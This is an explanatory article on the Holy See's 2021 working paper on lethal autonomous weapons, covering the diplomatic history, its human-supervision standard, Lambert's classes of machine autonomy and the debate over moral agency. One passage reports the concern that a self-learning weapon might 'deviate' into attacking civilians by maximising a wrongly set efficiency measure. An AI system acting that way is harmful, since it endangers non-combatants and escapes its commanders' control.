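# The Holy See's working paper on autonomous weapons and human moral agency

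## What is the Holy See's working paper, and what does it ask for?

The Holy See submitted the working paper *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* to a conference of states in Geneva in December 2021. The paper concerns weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Holy See wants a treaty on such weapons because it believes that no machine can make the moral judgement that a decision to kill requires.

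The Holy See is the governing authority of the Catholic Church. It is distinct from Vatican City, the small territory it governs, and it joins treaties, receives ambassadors and speaks at international meetings in its own right. It is a permanent observer at the United Nations rather than a member, but it is a full party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), with the same right as France or India to submit proposals.

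The CCW dates from 1980. Its bans and limits are in separate protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon, and each state chooses which protocols to accept. A 1995 protocol, for instance, banned lasers designed to blind people. A treaty on autonomous weapons could take the same form. The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference roughly every five years. The Holy See wrote its paper for the sixth review conference and has since written another for the seventh conference in November 2026 (Catholic World Report, *Holy See to UN weapons conference*, 2026).

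Between the large conferences, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done most of the work on autonomous weapons, which it took up in 2017. Its name is a little misleading, because most speakers represent governments and any party may attend. More than eighty parties did in 2018. The group adopts its reports by consensus, so a single objector can keep a proposal out of them.

Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) but have never agreed on a definition. A common starting point is *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which describes weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Selecting a target and using force against it are called the "critical functions". A drone that flies itself but waits for a person to choose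 the target lacks autonomy in these functions, which is the kind that matters for this debate.

The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) shows how much the missing definition matters. Some delegations meant a system that is under no human control after activation and outside the chain of command. Few armies would want such a system, so a ban on it would barely constrain them. Other delegations meant any system that can select and attack targets without human intervention, which might include the guns that already defend ships against incoming missiles. Delegations also disagreed on whether the weapons under discussion existed yet.

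All the states accepted that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies in full. Its main rules here are distinction (attacking fighters and military objects, not civilians), proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain) and precaution (taking feasible steps to spare civilians). States disagree on whether those rules are enough for a weapon that picks its own targets.

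A working paper is a document in which a party, or a body such as the Red Cross, sets out its position. The secretariat circulates it to the other parties. It binds nobody, not even the states that agree with it, unless the parties adopt its ideas in a decision.

### The date of the paper

The conference ran from 13 to 17 December 2021, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, which lists four working papers. The Holy See's is the third, CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3. The Red Cross submitted the first, and China submitted the second, on military uses of AI. In the fourth, Russia announced that it was leaving a regional group of states. The UN's document register dates the Holy See's paper 20 December, three days after the conference closed, but it gives the Red Cross and Chinese papers the same date, so that is probably when staff posted the files.

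The paper does not date from 2018, though it is easy to place it there because the GGE was discussing the same questions that year. The group's 2018 report lists all of that year's working papers in two annexes, numbers 1 to 7 for the April meeting and 8 to 14 for August. None comes from the Holy See, and WP.3 is Poland's. The Holy See did not first present the text to the group in 2021 either. UNODA's list of documents from the group's three sessions that year includes no Holy See paper or written contribution, though the list skips number 9.

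### Eight years of statements

By then the Holy See had been raising the subject for eight years. In November 2013, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then its representative in Geneva, told the CCW's annual meeting that armed drones and lethal autonomous weapons were different but shared many humanitarian implications and raised grave ethical questions (Tomasi, 2013, *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi*). In May 2014, at the first informal meeting of experts, he spoke of a growing "dehumanization of warfare", according to Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014). That November the Holy See (2014) asked states to go beyond reflection and enact the necessary measures, and called a purely military view "artificially reductive".

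The Holy See brought papers to the informal meetings of 2015 and 2016, which are separate from the 2021 paper. Abi Ghanem and Saldi (2021), of the Holy See's Geneva mission, include a statement for the 2016 meeting by Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, Tomasi's successor, in a collection of the Holy See's texts.

In 2018 the Holy See's contribution was spoken. Its delegation took part in the general exchange of views that opened the GGE's session on 9 April, and Jurkovič addressed the annual meeting of the parties on 22 November. Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) reports that Jurkovič urged haste to prevent an arms race and growing inequality and instability. In the version on Catholic Online, he urged the parties to take the "courageous and enlightened decision of prohibiting LAWS", as they had done with other types of weapons. Jurkovič used the Red Cross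 definition, which The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official* sets out at length. Under that definition, selecting a target covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it, and attacking covers neutralizing or damaging it as well as destroying it.

The GGE did not go that far in 2018, but it affirmed ten "possible guiding principles", without prejudice to later discussions. Two of them bear closely on the Holy See's case. Under principle (b), humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and states should consider this over a weapon's whole life cycle. Under principle (h), policy on these technologies should not anthropomorphize them (treat them as people).

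Both principles suit a church that denies machines any moral standing. But (b) falls short of what the Holy See has wanted, which is a human being present in the decision itself. A state could satisfy (b) by naming an officer to answer afterwards for whatever the weapon does, even if that officer never chose, or never saw, the people it struck. A government that opposes new law can also cite (h) to argue that an autonomous weapon is a tool like any other, and that the existing rules on tools are enough.

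The same report records widely different proposals. Some delegations proposed a binding treaty, and Austria, Brazil and Chile submitted a draft mandate to negotiate one. Other proposals included a political declaration and more work on how to apply existing law. Another view was that no further legal measures were needed.

In August 2021, four months before the review conference, the Holy See's mission raised a more concrete concern with the experts about swarms of small "kamikaze" drones. According to Catholic News Service's *Vatican* (2021), the mission objected that the swarms could mistakenly target innocent civilians, and that using them in cities was particularly dangerous. The National Catholic Register's *Vatican* quotes the mission as saying that weapons with such indiscriminate effects would stand "in stark contradiction" with IHL.

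### "Normative" and "operational"

The second half of the paper's title takes its wording from the GGE's mandate for 2021, which included possible recommendations to the review conference on a "normative and operational framework" for LAWS (Human Rights Watch, 2021). The Holy See added its own concern to that phrase.

"Normative" refers to rules about what states and soldiers may and may not do. These rules could be set out in a treaty or in a political declaration that no court could enforce. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, states disagreed more fundamentally on whether existing international law is clear enough or whether they need new binding rules, standards or best practices. When a 2019 draft text used the term "normative instrument", the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2019) objected that its practical meaning was unclear and that it would apparently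 not be legally binding.

"Operational" refers to the arrangements that make a rule work on an actual weapon in an actual unit. The 2018 report covers human involvement at each stage of a weapon's life: political direction before development, research, testing and certification, deployment and training, use and the power to abort, and assessment afterwards. On deployment, delegations said that people must set and adjust the weapon's mission and make the concrete decisions on when and where to use force, and that the chain of command must keep a communication link to the weapon, even if it is intermittent.

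"Translating" has a fairly definite meaning here, which an example from the general debate, not from the Holy See's text, can illustrate. The ethical concern is that a machine cannot answer for a death. A norm that follows from it might be that no weapon may attack unless a person has made the decision and can be held to it. The operational rules would then have to specify what that person must know about the target, how long the decision may stand before someone has to renew it, and what happens when the radio link fails. Most states could accept the concern, but agreement gets much harder at the later steps because rules begin to exclude particular weapons there.

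### The premise and the demands

A later Holy See statement shows the paper's ethical premise. Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, told the GGE that autonomous weapons cannot count as morally responsible entities, and that the human person has a unique capacity for moral judgement which no set of algorithms can replicate, however complex. A footnote to the second claim cites WP.3, the 2021 paper, with a "cf." The wording is therefore Archbishop Balestrero's and not a quotation, but the footnote shows that the Holy See regards the paper as having made this argument.

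Monsignor John Putzer, then in charge of the Holy See's mission in Geneva, set out the practical demands in a speech to the conference that same week, on 15 December 2021. Zengarini (2021) reported the speech for Vatican News in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*. The speech is separate from the working paper, and the phrases below are Putzer's.

Putzer expressed disappointment at how little the Group of Governmental Experts had achieved and proposed a standard requiring states to ensure "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision over weapon systems". Putzer argued that only human beings can see the results of their actions and grasp how cause leads to effect, while a lethal autonomous weapon system could never understand the meaning of what it did.

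Putzer considers supervision adequate when it preserves ethical principles and ensures compliance with IHL. This test is based on results and sets no number of operators or minimum time for reflection. Supervision that is adequate for a missile-defence gun on the open sea might be wholly inadequate for a drone over a town.

"Meaningful" supervision keeps the human person as the point of reference in research, development and use, even where no specific legal rule applies. On this point Putzer invoked the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in cases no treaty covers. If the clause has legal force of its own, a state cannot defend an autonomous weapon merely by pointing out that no protocol mentions it.

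"Consistent" is the most demanding of the three. It requires that a weapon never have the capacity to contradict what the human authority has set as the main purpose or result of its intervention. Because Putzer spoke of capacity, a weapon that could depart from its commander's purpose fails the test even if it never has. This condition is hard for a self-learning system to meet, because such a system keeps changing its behaviour from data after it is built, and its makers cannot list in advance everything it might do.

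Yet the same condition still allows a weapon a good deal of independence. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to destroy the tanks in a certain valley, and it finds and attacks them by itself. It has not contradicted the order, but no person has chosen any of the targets. If the Holy See wants a person behind each decision to kill, that requirement has to come from "adequate" and "meaningful", which are looser terms. "Supervision" does not settle the question either, because in ordinary use a supervisor may watch and step in without making every choice. It was one of four words used in the 2018 discussions, alongside control, oversight and judgement. Balestrero's 2024 statement asks for more clarity on "appropriate control" and "human judgement", the terms then in the chair's draft, so the Holy See was not alone in having this difficulty.

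The formula has nevertheless remained in use. In *The Church’s call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, the Catholic Bishops’ Conference of England and Wales uses it to describe what a binding international framework should ensure.

After setting out the standard, Putzer asked states to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument and, in the meantime, to observe a moratorium on the development and use of LAWS. States can declare a moratorium without waiting for a treaty text, which matters because talks in the forum had already run for years. The request is also broad, since it covers development as well as use.

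The remaining proposal was for an international organization for artificial intelligence that would help all states take part in "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses". The wording closely follows Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises the treaty's members the same sort of exchange in civilian nuclear technology. The similarity suggests a comparable bargain, in which states accept limits on the weapon and receive a share in the peaceful technology. The proposal also addresses a concern that the GGE recorded in 2018, when it affirmed that measures under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.

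Putzer named no category of weapon to ban, so what the proposed standard would forbid outright and what it would only regulate has to be inferred. Presumably, a weapon that nobody could supervise to the required degree would be unlawful, and one that people could supervise would be lawful under conditions. Human Rights Watch, in the same month, asked for an instrument with both prohibitions and regulations, and specifically for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Balestrero's later statement fits this reading of Putzer's standard, since it supports identifying the systems that are wholly or partly incompatible with IHL and setting prohibitions and restrictions accordingly, while also taking ethical considerations into account. This position is more lawyerly than Jurkovič's call in 2018 simply to prohibit LAWS, but not necessarily more lenient. If LAWS are defined as weapons without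 human control, the two positions would have much the same effect.

### What the conference decided

The prospects were already poor when Putzer spoke, because the GGE had held its last session of the year from 2 to 8 December and failed to agree on a way forward. Zengarini writes that a majority of states favoured a legal and moral limit on autonomy in weapons, and that the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia were among those resisting it.

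According to Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022*, the parties at the review conference gave the GGE ten more days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and work out, by consensus, possible measures and other options related to the "normative and operational framework". The decision is recorded in the conference's final document, which the UN library catalogues as the United Nations' *Final document of the 6th Review Conference* (2022) and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* dates to 27 April 2022. The parties did not order treaty negotiations or declare a moratorium, and the consensus rule allowed states that had resisted a treaty in December to resist it again the following year.

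## How does the Holy See tell an automatic weapon from an autonomous one?

The philosopher closest to the Holy See's delegation distinguishes automatic weapons from autonomous ones by their predictability. Both work without an operator, but an automatic weapon does exactly what its makers planned, while nobody can fully predict what an autonomous weapon will do.

The Holy See's thinking on this began well before the 2021 paper. *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (De La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, 2017) collects the Holy See's papers of 2015 and 2016 and a longer study by Dominique Lambert, a professor at the University of Namur in Belgium. Although the study is Lambert's own work and not a statement of the Holy See, a priest at the Geneva mission translated it into English and adopted Lambert's terms in the editorial he wrote with a colleague. Lambert also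 addressed the GGE as an invited expert in 2018, according to the United Nations report of that session.

Lambert's model of an automatic system is the servomechanism, a device that responds to a known stimulus in a planned way. One of his examples of autonomy is a tossed coin, which will land heads or tails, though nobody knows which. A machine of this sort has a complete list of possible actions, and only its choice on a given occasion is uncertain. Lambert thinks people can still supervise it indirectly by fixing the list and the area in which it operates. He distinguishes such machines from "innovative" ones, for which nobody has the complete list.

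The Holy See's own papers define autonomy inconsistently. In 2015 it defined an autonomous weapon as one that can innovate, behaving in ways the responsible user has neither foreseen nor prescribed. A year later it defined one as a weapon that can identify, select and act against a target without human supervision, and accepted that some such weapons cannot reprogram themselves. A perfectly predictable gun that identifies, selects and fires at targets unsupervised would therefore be autonomous under the 2016 definition but not the 2015 one.

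The Holy See's case for a ban did not depend on whether a weapon was called automatic or autonomous. It explained in 2015 that it wanted to ban weapons that combine lethal power with a possible loss of effective control, which could include automatic weapons. COMECE (2019), the commission of the European Union's bishops' conferences, which is separate from the Holy See, put more weight on the labels. It asked for a clear distinction between remote-controlled, automated and autonomous weapons.

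### The three scales of 2016

In its 2016 paper, the Holy See proposed describing any armed robot by its supervision, predictability and environment. It set a condition for each, and a robot that meets all three can be under "significant" human control. Mauri, in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, treats this as the Holy See's version of "meaningful human control", the most common phrase in the wider debate.

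Supervision can vary in degree and duration. It may lapse for a while if someone outside the machine can switch off the autonomous mode or the machine itself returns control to a person, but a person must be able to disable the autonomous mode at any time.

The robot is predictable if people know everything it might do. They need not know which action it will take at a particular moment, so Lambert's coin would count as predictable.

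The environment includes the geographical boundaries, the people and goods inside them, and the events likely to happen there. All of this has to be "perfectly circumscribed and known".

A machine can work within a well-marked perimeter and still be autonomous. The Holy See gives the example of an unarmed robot that makes repairs inside a nuclear power plant without supervision. The robot can reprogram itself, so nobody knows what it might do.

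The conditions are very hard to meet if read literally, because no commander knows everyone in a battle zone, let alone every likely event. The difficulty is sharper in the 2015 paper, where the Holy See wrote that users of an armed robot must be sure it will never do what they have ruled out, then conceded that no software can guarantee this absolutely because of logical limits on what algorithms can do. Taken strictly, this requirement would rule out many guided weapons that nobody in Geneva is proposing to ban. Mauri reads the supervision condition more modestly, as enough supervision to call off a particular sortie. On this reading, the Holy See's main concern is whether human control is present in each engagement.

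### Lambert's classes and the "innovative" machine

Lambert sorts robots by asking what people still control: the steering, the power to step in, the programming and the learning.

| Class | Who steers? | Can a person step in? | Do people control programming and learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | A person | Yes | Yes |
| Strongly supervised | The machine | Yes | Yes |
| Weakly supervised | The machine | Yes | No, so it is "innovative" |
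| Weakly autonomous | The machine | No | Yes |
| Strongly autonomous | The machine | No | No, so it is "innovative" |

Most of the military drones flying when Lambert wrote were in the top row. An operator with a stop button may be watching an innovative machine, and not every unwatched machine is innovative, so "innovative" is not simply the far end of the scale. Lambert counts supervision as significant only if it is at least strong, so a stop button alone is not enough.

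The table also has no row for automatic weapons. If nobody can intervene and the makers know everything the weapon will do, it belongs with the weakly autonomous machines, even though Lambert began by separating automatic from autonomous. His classes match the degree of human control much better than that distinction.

A machine can become innovative by self-learning or by self-programming. A self-learning machine finds correlations in the data it collects, forms new categories from them and uses those categories in later actions. People keep control if a human tutor chooses the data and directs the process, but the machine may also learn without a tutor. A self-programming machine changes its own code, for example with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters a program and keeps the version that best fits some criterion.

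An innovative armed robot may leave the area its commander set or pursue something other than the commander's objective, so Lambert wants states to prohibit such robots, including research on them. He does not object to autonomy as such, and welcomes systems that take over an aircraft when its pilot collapses and robots that explore parts of space people cannot reach. Civilian research on innovative machines could continue under a military ban.

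The Holy See's mission raised the same worry in August 2021. In a statement to the GGE, quoted by Catholic Review, it said that a self-learning or self-programming weapon might "deviate" into attacking non-combatants in order to maximize efficiency. This could happen without a malfunction if the weapon did very well by the measure its makers gave it but that measure was wrong.

A harder case is a weapon that learns only in the factory. Engineers might train an image-recognition system on pictures of tanks, freeze it and install it in a drone. They chose the data and directed the learning, so the drone is not innovative in Lambert's sense. Yet they cannot list in advance every object it will take for a tank, and it is doubtful that they know "all" its behaviours, as the 2016 paper requires. The 2018 GGE report has a similar gap, because it describes self-learning as learning without training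 data supplied from outside. The mission's August 2021 statement came nearer to the problem. According to CathNews, it warned that a weapon whose learning drew on a limited set of samples could acquire an unidentified bias and mistake its targets, which can happen just as easily when the learning takes place in a factory.

### Supervision that comes too late

A supervised weapon acts first, and the person watching it intervenes afterwards if there is time. Lambert argues that in many critical situations there will not be time, and the operator will only observe the damage. Supervision then becomes what Lambert calls "a lure", a false reassurance that somebody is in control when in practice nobody is.

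Mauri says such weapons fail the Holy See's test even when people keep control of the programming and learning. The 2016 paper does not mention reaction time, but Mauri's reading is fair, because a right to disable the weapon "at any time" is of little use to someone who has only half a second to act.

### Three weapons on the three scales

Once a soldier has buried an anti-personnel mine, nobody supervises it or can call it off. Its behaviour is entirely predictable, since enough weight on the plate sets it off. The army may have mapped the edges of the minefield, but it cannot know who will walk there next week or in twenty years. So the mine fails on supervision and environment, though it is about as automatic as a weapon can be. Autonomous weapons trouble Lambert because they combine an intention to harm with a weakened link between the person and the effect, and he already finds this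 combination, to some extent, in mines.

A ship's close-in defence gun fires by itself at incoming missiles that match set parameters. People know what it can do, and on the open sea there is little else for it to hit. A missile that travels at 300 metres a second and appears three kilometres away arrives in ten seconds, which hardly gives a sailor enough time to judge the engagement. The crew still has real control because it decides when to switch the gun on, though that control is weaker near a busy airport than in mid-ocean. Delegations in 2018 discussed whether such guns belonged in the GGE's mandate. Mauri excludes weapons aimed at objects from the analysis because killing people is the more morally sensitive case, but notes that weapons aimed at objects still raise legal questions.

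Suppose an armed drone keeps learning as it flies over a city, and an operator can abort the attack. The drone may pass on supervision if the radio link holds and the operator has time to act. It fails on predictability because what it classifies as a target may change during the flight, and on environment because nobody knows who is in the streets. In Lambert's terms, the drone is weakly supervised and therefore innovative, and it would remain so with a better abort button.

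The drone is the most technically sophisticated of the three weapons, followed by the gun and then the mine. The gun is under much more human control than the other two, which both fail on that measure for nearly opposite reasons.

### Does the distinction survive the rival definitions?

The Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, which Archbishop Jurkovič quoted in November 2018, depends only on the critical functions of selecting and attacking a target. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive, as Lambert cites it, gives almost the same definition, a weapon that can select and engage targets without human intervention once activated. Neither definition depends on how predictable the weapon is.

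A mine can therefore count as autonomous. The Red Cross includes detecting a target under selection, and a mine's pressure plate does detect. The Catholic Spirit's report on Archbishop Jurkovič's speech called the land mine the first such weapon, though the words are the reporter's, not the archbishop's.

A definition can exclude mines, but the exclusion may be too broad. One formula that delegations put forward in 2018 covered unmanned systems "other than ammunition". Lambert makes a similar exception. He assumes that a physical robot can usually be recovered after use, so he does not count a cruise missile as a robot. But a "kamikaze" drone also destroys itself, so either exception could exclude the swarms that the Holy See's mission warned about in 2021.

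The distinction between automatic and autonomous weapons therefore can't determine which weapons need new rules. By using the Red Cross definition, the Holy See accepted that even a wholly predictable weapon may need them. Predictability still matters as one of the three scales, and it helps to explain why a self-learning weapon is worse than one that doesn't learn, used in the same place with the same crew. This use of the distinction is more limited than the two terms first suggest, but easier to defend.

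### The objection that there is no line

Some delegations in 2018 thought it helpful to separate autonomy from semi-autonomy or automation. Others replied that autonomy is a spectrum and not "an on/off phenomenon", with no clear point at which it becomes a problem. A single weapon can also be more autonomous in some functions than in others. It might navigate entirely by itself but leave every decision to fire to a person, or the reverse. A threshold based on today's technology could also soon be out of date.

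In their 2017 editorial, the staff of the Holy See's mission had already accepted that there is a spectrum of possible interactions between a machine and a person. Support grew in the GGE for not basing the distinction on the technology. Delegations generally treated human control as the core concept and argued for looking at its level and nature instead of purely technical criteria. Some added that policy should drive the definitions rather than follow from them.

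This answers only half of the objection, because control also comes in degrees. Ten seconds to veto an attack gives more control than one second and less than a minute, and the 2016 paper doesn't specify how much is enough. Some delegations said in 2018 that the notion of human control had its own difficulties. Still, lawmakers often set limits on things that vary by degree, such as driving speed. To do this, they need a reason to care about the quantity and a number they can defend. The three scales provide the reason, but states would have to agree on the numbers, probably separately for each type of weapon and setting.

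Catholic texts of 2026 put more emphasis on human control and less on the distinction between automatic and autonomous weapons. The USCCB, the conference of Catholic bishops in the United States, describes autonomous weapons as "preprogrammed" with algorithms that search for targets by profile, which sounds closer to what Lambert calls automatic. In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), Pope Leo XIV wrote that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". "Opaque" fits the self-learning drone whose behaviour nobody can foresee, while "automated" also covers a predictable machine if it leaves no person in effective control of the decision.

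## Why does the Holy See reserve the decision to kill to human beings?

The Holy See regards killing as a moral decision, and it believes that only human beings have moral agency, which is the capacity to judge right and wrong, to act on that judgement and to answer for the act. This argument applies whether or not a machine is predictable. Archbishop Tomasi, as quoted by the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, was speaking of "pre-programmed, automated technical systems" when he raised the point in Geneva in 2013.

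The argument has four steps, which the Holy See has set out in various texts since 2014.

1. A decision to kill calls for moral judgement. Tomasi told the CCW's experts in 2014 that nobody can properly make such a decision without compassion and insight, which he regarded as human qualities. The Holy See's 2015 paper, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint, adds prudence.
2. Only a being that understands its acts and can answer for them can judge morally. The Holy See wrote in 2015 that taking responsibility for one's actions is "intrinsically human". In 2019, according to Mauri, it traced responsibility to the human person's nature as "a free and rational being".
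3. A machine is an object, not a subject. The bishops of England and Wales cite the 2021 working paper for the claim that a weapons system cannot truly "think, feel, decide or be accountable" for its actions. Merlo, in *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*, reports that Archbishop Balestrero said much the same in March 2024 and called machines "objects and not subjects".
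4. So a person must decide each use of lethal force. Tomasi said in 2014 that meaningful human intervention "must always be present", and in 2016 the Holy See objected to handing a machine "the decision of life or death". The bishops also credit the 2021 paper with the standard of supervision that Putzer proposed in his speech.

Even the United States, which opposes a treaty, accepts the third step. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE, it wrote that machines "are not intervening moral agents". It concluded that the people who use autonomous weapons remain responsible for what happens, so there is no gap in moral responsibility.

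The fourth step needs a premise that is not in the first three. If the first three steps are right, a machine cannot make a moral decision about killing. But a person who sends the weapon out might still make one decision that covers many attacks. The Holy See and the United States disagree mostly about whether that one decision is enough.

### Prudence, compassion and the face of the other

The Holy See's 2015 paper takes its idea of prudence from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, for whom it is the virtue of applying general knowledge to particular situations. Prudence comes from experience. A prudent judge, for example, has to work out what a law is for and which facts about the people in court are relevant to it, and has to deal with vague terms and conflicting laws.

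Sometimes a person applying a rule must break it to serve its purpose. Suppose soldiers have orders to shoot anyone who carries a rifle past a certain line, and an old man walks up to hand in his hunting gun. A sensible soldier sees that the order was meant for attackers. The Holy See asked how anyone could program a machine to break its own rules, and added in 2016 that a machine able to reprogram itself would still be following rules.

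This part of the argument is the most vulnerable to technical progress. In 2015 the Holy See was thinking mainly of formal logic and of programs that modify themselves. A system that has learned from thousands of examples may contain no written rule about rifles and might well hold its fire. The Holy See could fairly answer that the system has matched a pattern without understanding why the old man's life matters, but that answer depends on the third step and no longer on anything the machine fails to do.

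The Holy See's argument also relies on compassion. The 2015 paper draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that meeting another person face to face awakens conscience and responsibility. Someone present on the battlefield may be moved by an enemy's suffering, or notice a chance to start talking again. The Holy See compared armed machines to psychopaths, who are insensitive to such signs. It anticipated the reply that engineers could build a machine to detect distress and imitate sympathy, and answered that real empathy means sharing the other's burden. In 2016 it added that this requires a body that can feel what the other feels.

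Levinas helps to explain what an army loses when it removes people from the field, but he is much less help in deciding which weapons to prohibit, because much modern killing involves no encounter. An artillery crew, for example, rarely sees the people it hits. The Holy See does worry about distance, and its *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* repeated a warning that remote control has dulled people's sense of the devastation weapons cause. But the Holy See is not asking the CCW to ban artillery.

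### Choice and decision

Pope Francis restated the third step in a June 2024 speech to G7 leaders, which Balestrero quoted to the GGE two months later. He said that a machine makes a "choice", which is the output of a technical procedure, while a human being can also make a "decision", which demands a practical evaluation. An ethical decision considers an action's outcomes as well as "the values at stake and the duties that derive from those values".

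If a drone's software rates one figure on a roof as 94 per cent likely to be an enemy fighter and another as 71 per cent likely, and picks the first, it has made a choice in Francis's terms, but nobody has yet considered whether the man should die. His wording at the G7 fits this distinction: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." On his account, a machine could not decide to kill even if its owners wanted it to, but they can let its choice replace a decision.

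A critic could say that this settles the matter by definition. If only persons can make decisions, then machines do not make them, but it does not follow that machines may not select targets. To reach that conclusion, the Holy See still needs its first step, that killing requires a decision.

Secular writers have drawn a similar line. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) criticizes a rival definition for calling the weapons "artificial agents". It treats agency as a "thick" concept, one that carries ethical weight as well as describing something, and so denies it to all machines except the most advanced ones in science fiction. The Holy See makes no such exception, holding that these weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects". Its Geneva staff argued in 2017 that a machine is a complex set of circuits, which will not persuade anyone who thinks the brain is also a material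 system. But the more modest claim, that existing machines are not agents, is enough for a treaty on the weapons that armies can build now.

### When the weapon makes no mistake

The argument from moral agency is easy to confuse with the objection that autonomous weapons are too unreliable, partly because the Holy See makes both. Mauri calls this kind of objection temporary, because it loses its force once the technology performs as well as people do. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, made the same point in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), asking of bans based on current technology, "What if technology improves?" Tomasi had already given the Holy See's answer in 2014, when he said that even if programmers could build an "ethical governor" that kept a weapon within the rules on distinction and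 proportionality, that would not be sufficient.

The other objection is that nobody could be held responsible. Tomasi spoke of an "accountability vacuum", but the Holy See was more careful a year later. It accepted that final responsibility lies with the authority that puts the machine into action, and quoted a Latin maxim under which whoever acts through another acts himself. It worried, however, that the authority could always evade responsibility by blaming a software bug, a design fault or a jammed signal. Good record-keeping and determined investigators might go some way to meet that worry.

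Mauri, who served on the Holy See's delegation to the GGE, describes a case in which neither objection applies. An autonomous weapon kills an enemy combatant in compliance with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and no question of accountability arises. According to Mauri, the Holy See would still object, because no person controlled the decision to attack this particular man.

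Critics of autonomous weapons usually describe the wrong as a loss of dignity. The ICRC's *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) summarizes the argument that it matters not only whether people are killed but how, including the process that leads to their deaths. Archbishop Jurkovič said in 2017 that for a machine a human person is "only a datum". Mauri collects similar arguments from scholars. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, compared the weapons to a mechanized pesticide. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a killing has meaning only if someone does it for a reason, and that a machine cannot grasp the significance of its acts. Thompson Chengeta bases his objection on *ubuntu*, an African idea that nobody can be human in isolation.

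The Holy See bases its position on theology, since it sees the enemy as a person made in the image of God. Mauri's survey suggests that people can reach the same conclusion without that belief. Human Rights Watch notes that Buddhist and Muslim groups joined Christian ones in a 2023 statement calling for urgent action.

Still, dignity is a hard standard to apply. When a shell lands on a trench and kills a soldier, nobody has considered him individually either. If his death is compatible with his dignity, then dignity cannot require anyone to think about each victim. At most, it requires someone to judge each attack with a fair idea of who will be there.

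### The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons

The opposing case starts with the civilians whom better weapons might save. In the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), the American delegation gave the GGE five ways in which autonomy could protect them:

- Weapons can destroy or disarm themselves once they have served their purpose.
- Software can search hours of surveillance video and alert commanders to civilians they would have missed.
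- Planners can estimate the likely damage from a strike in minutes, where it once took hours or days.
- Weapons that find and track their own targets can hit more accurately, with fewer and smaller warheads.
- Robots that scout ahead, or guns that shoot down incoming mortar shells, give soldiers time to work out who is attacking them before they fire back.

The best-known example in the paper is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The US delegation concluded that states should encourage such innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it. In its second paper, that August, the delegation went further, arguing that using a technology that protects civilians is probably "more ethical than refraining from such use".

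Others have made the case more generally. CNA (2018), an American research organization, recommended that the CCW's discussions focus less on process, such as human control, and more on the outcome, by which it means fewer attacks on the wrong people. Mauri describes a group of legal scholars who think that machines may come to understand a battlefield better than soldiers do, and that existing IHL covers such machines. *Autonomous Weapons*, a law article that also defends the existing rules, reports that most major military powers oppose new ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the moral challenge that restricting autonomous weapons becomes ethically problematic if they would kill fewer innocent people than weapons under human control.

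The American examples support a weaker claim than this. The crews chose the bridge they bombed, and a person who reads a damage estimate still has to decide whether to strike. The Holy See's argument applies to almost none of that technology. The paper's closest example to the disputed case is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases smaller munitions to find and attack tanks and armoured vehicles. None of the examples compares an autonomous weapon with soldiers doing the same job among civilians.

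But machines might one day do better in such a comparison, and the Catholic position has to allow for that. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales accepts that autonomous weapons may be more precise, cause fewer civilian casualties and reduce the role of fear and vengeance in battle. It says these benefits do not override the need for human supervision, but it does not say whether saving enough lives would.

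The Holy See can also dispute that autonomous weapons would save lives overall. Tomasi argued in 2014 that a government that puts none of its own soldiers in danger risks less politically by going to war, and that other states would soon copy the weapons. A machine that halves the civilian deaths in each battle saves nobody if there are twice as many battles. This reply is sound, but it depends on a prediction about consequences, so by relying on it the Holy See gives up the claim that delegation would be wrong whatever the results.

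### Soldiers without mercy

The record of human soldiers complicates the argument that people should make the decision to kill because they are capable of compassion. Tomasi conceded that imperfect people "may not perfectly apply such qualities in the heat of war". He also said that studies show human beings are innately averse to killing, but he did not name any.

In 2015, the Holy See addressed the objection that vengeful soldiers commit terrible abuses and programmed machines would not. It replied that an officer or soldier with serious training in the rules and in human values can do a great deal to reduce the barbarity of war. That is surely true of some soldiers, but the Holy See was comparing the best soldiers with the machine, and a government choosing a weapon has to consider the average and worst soldiers as well.

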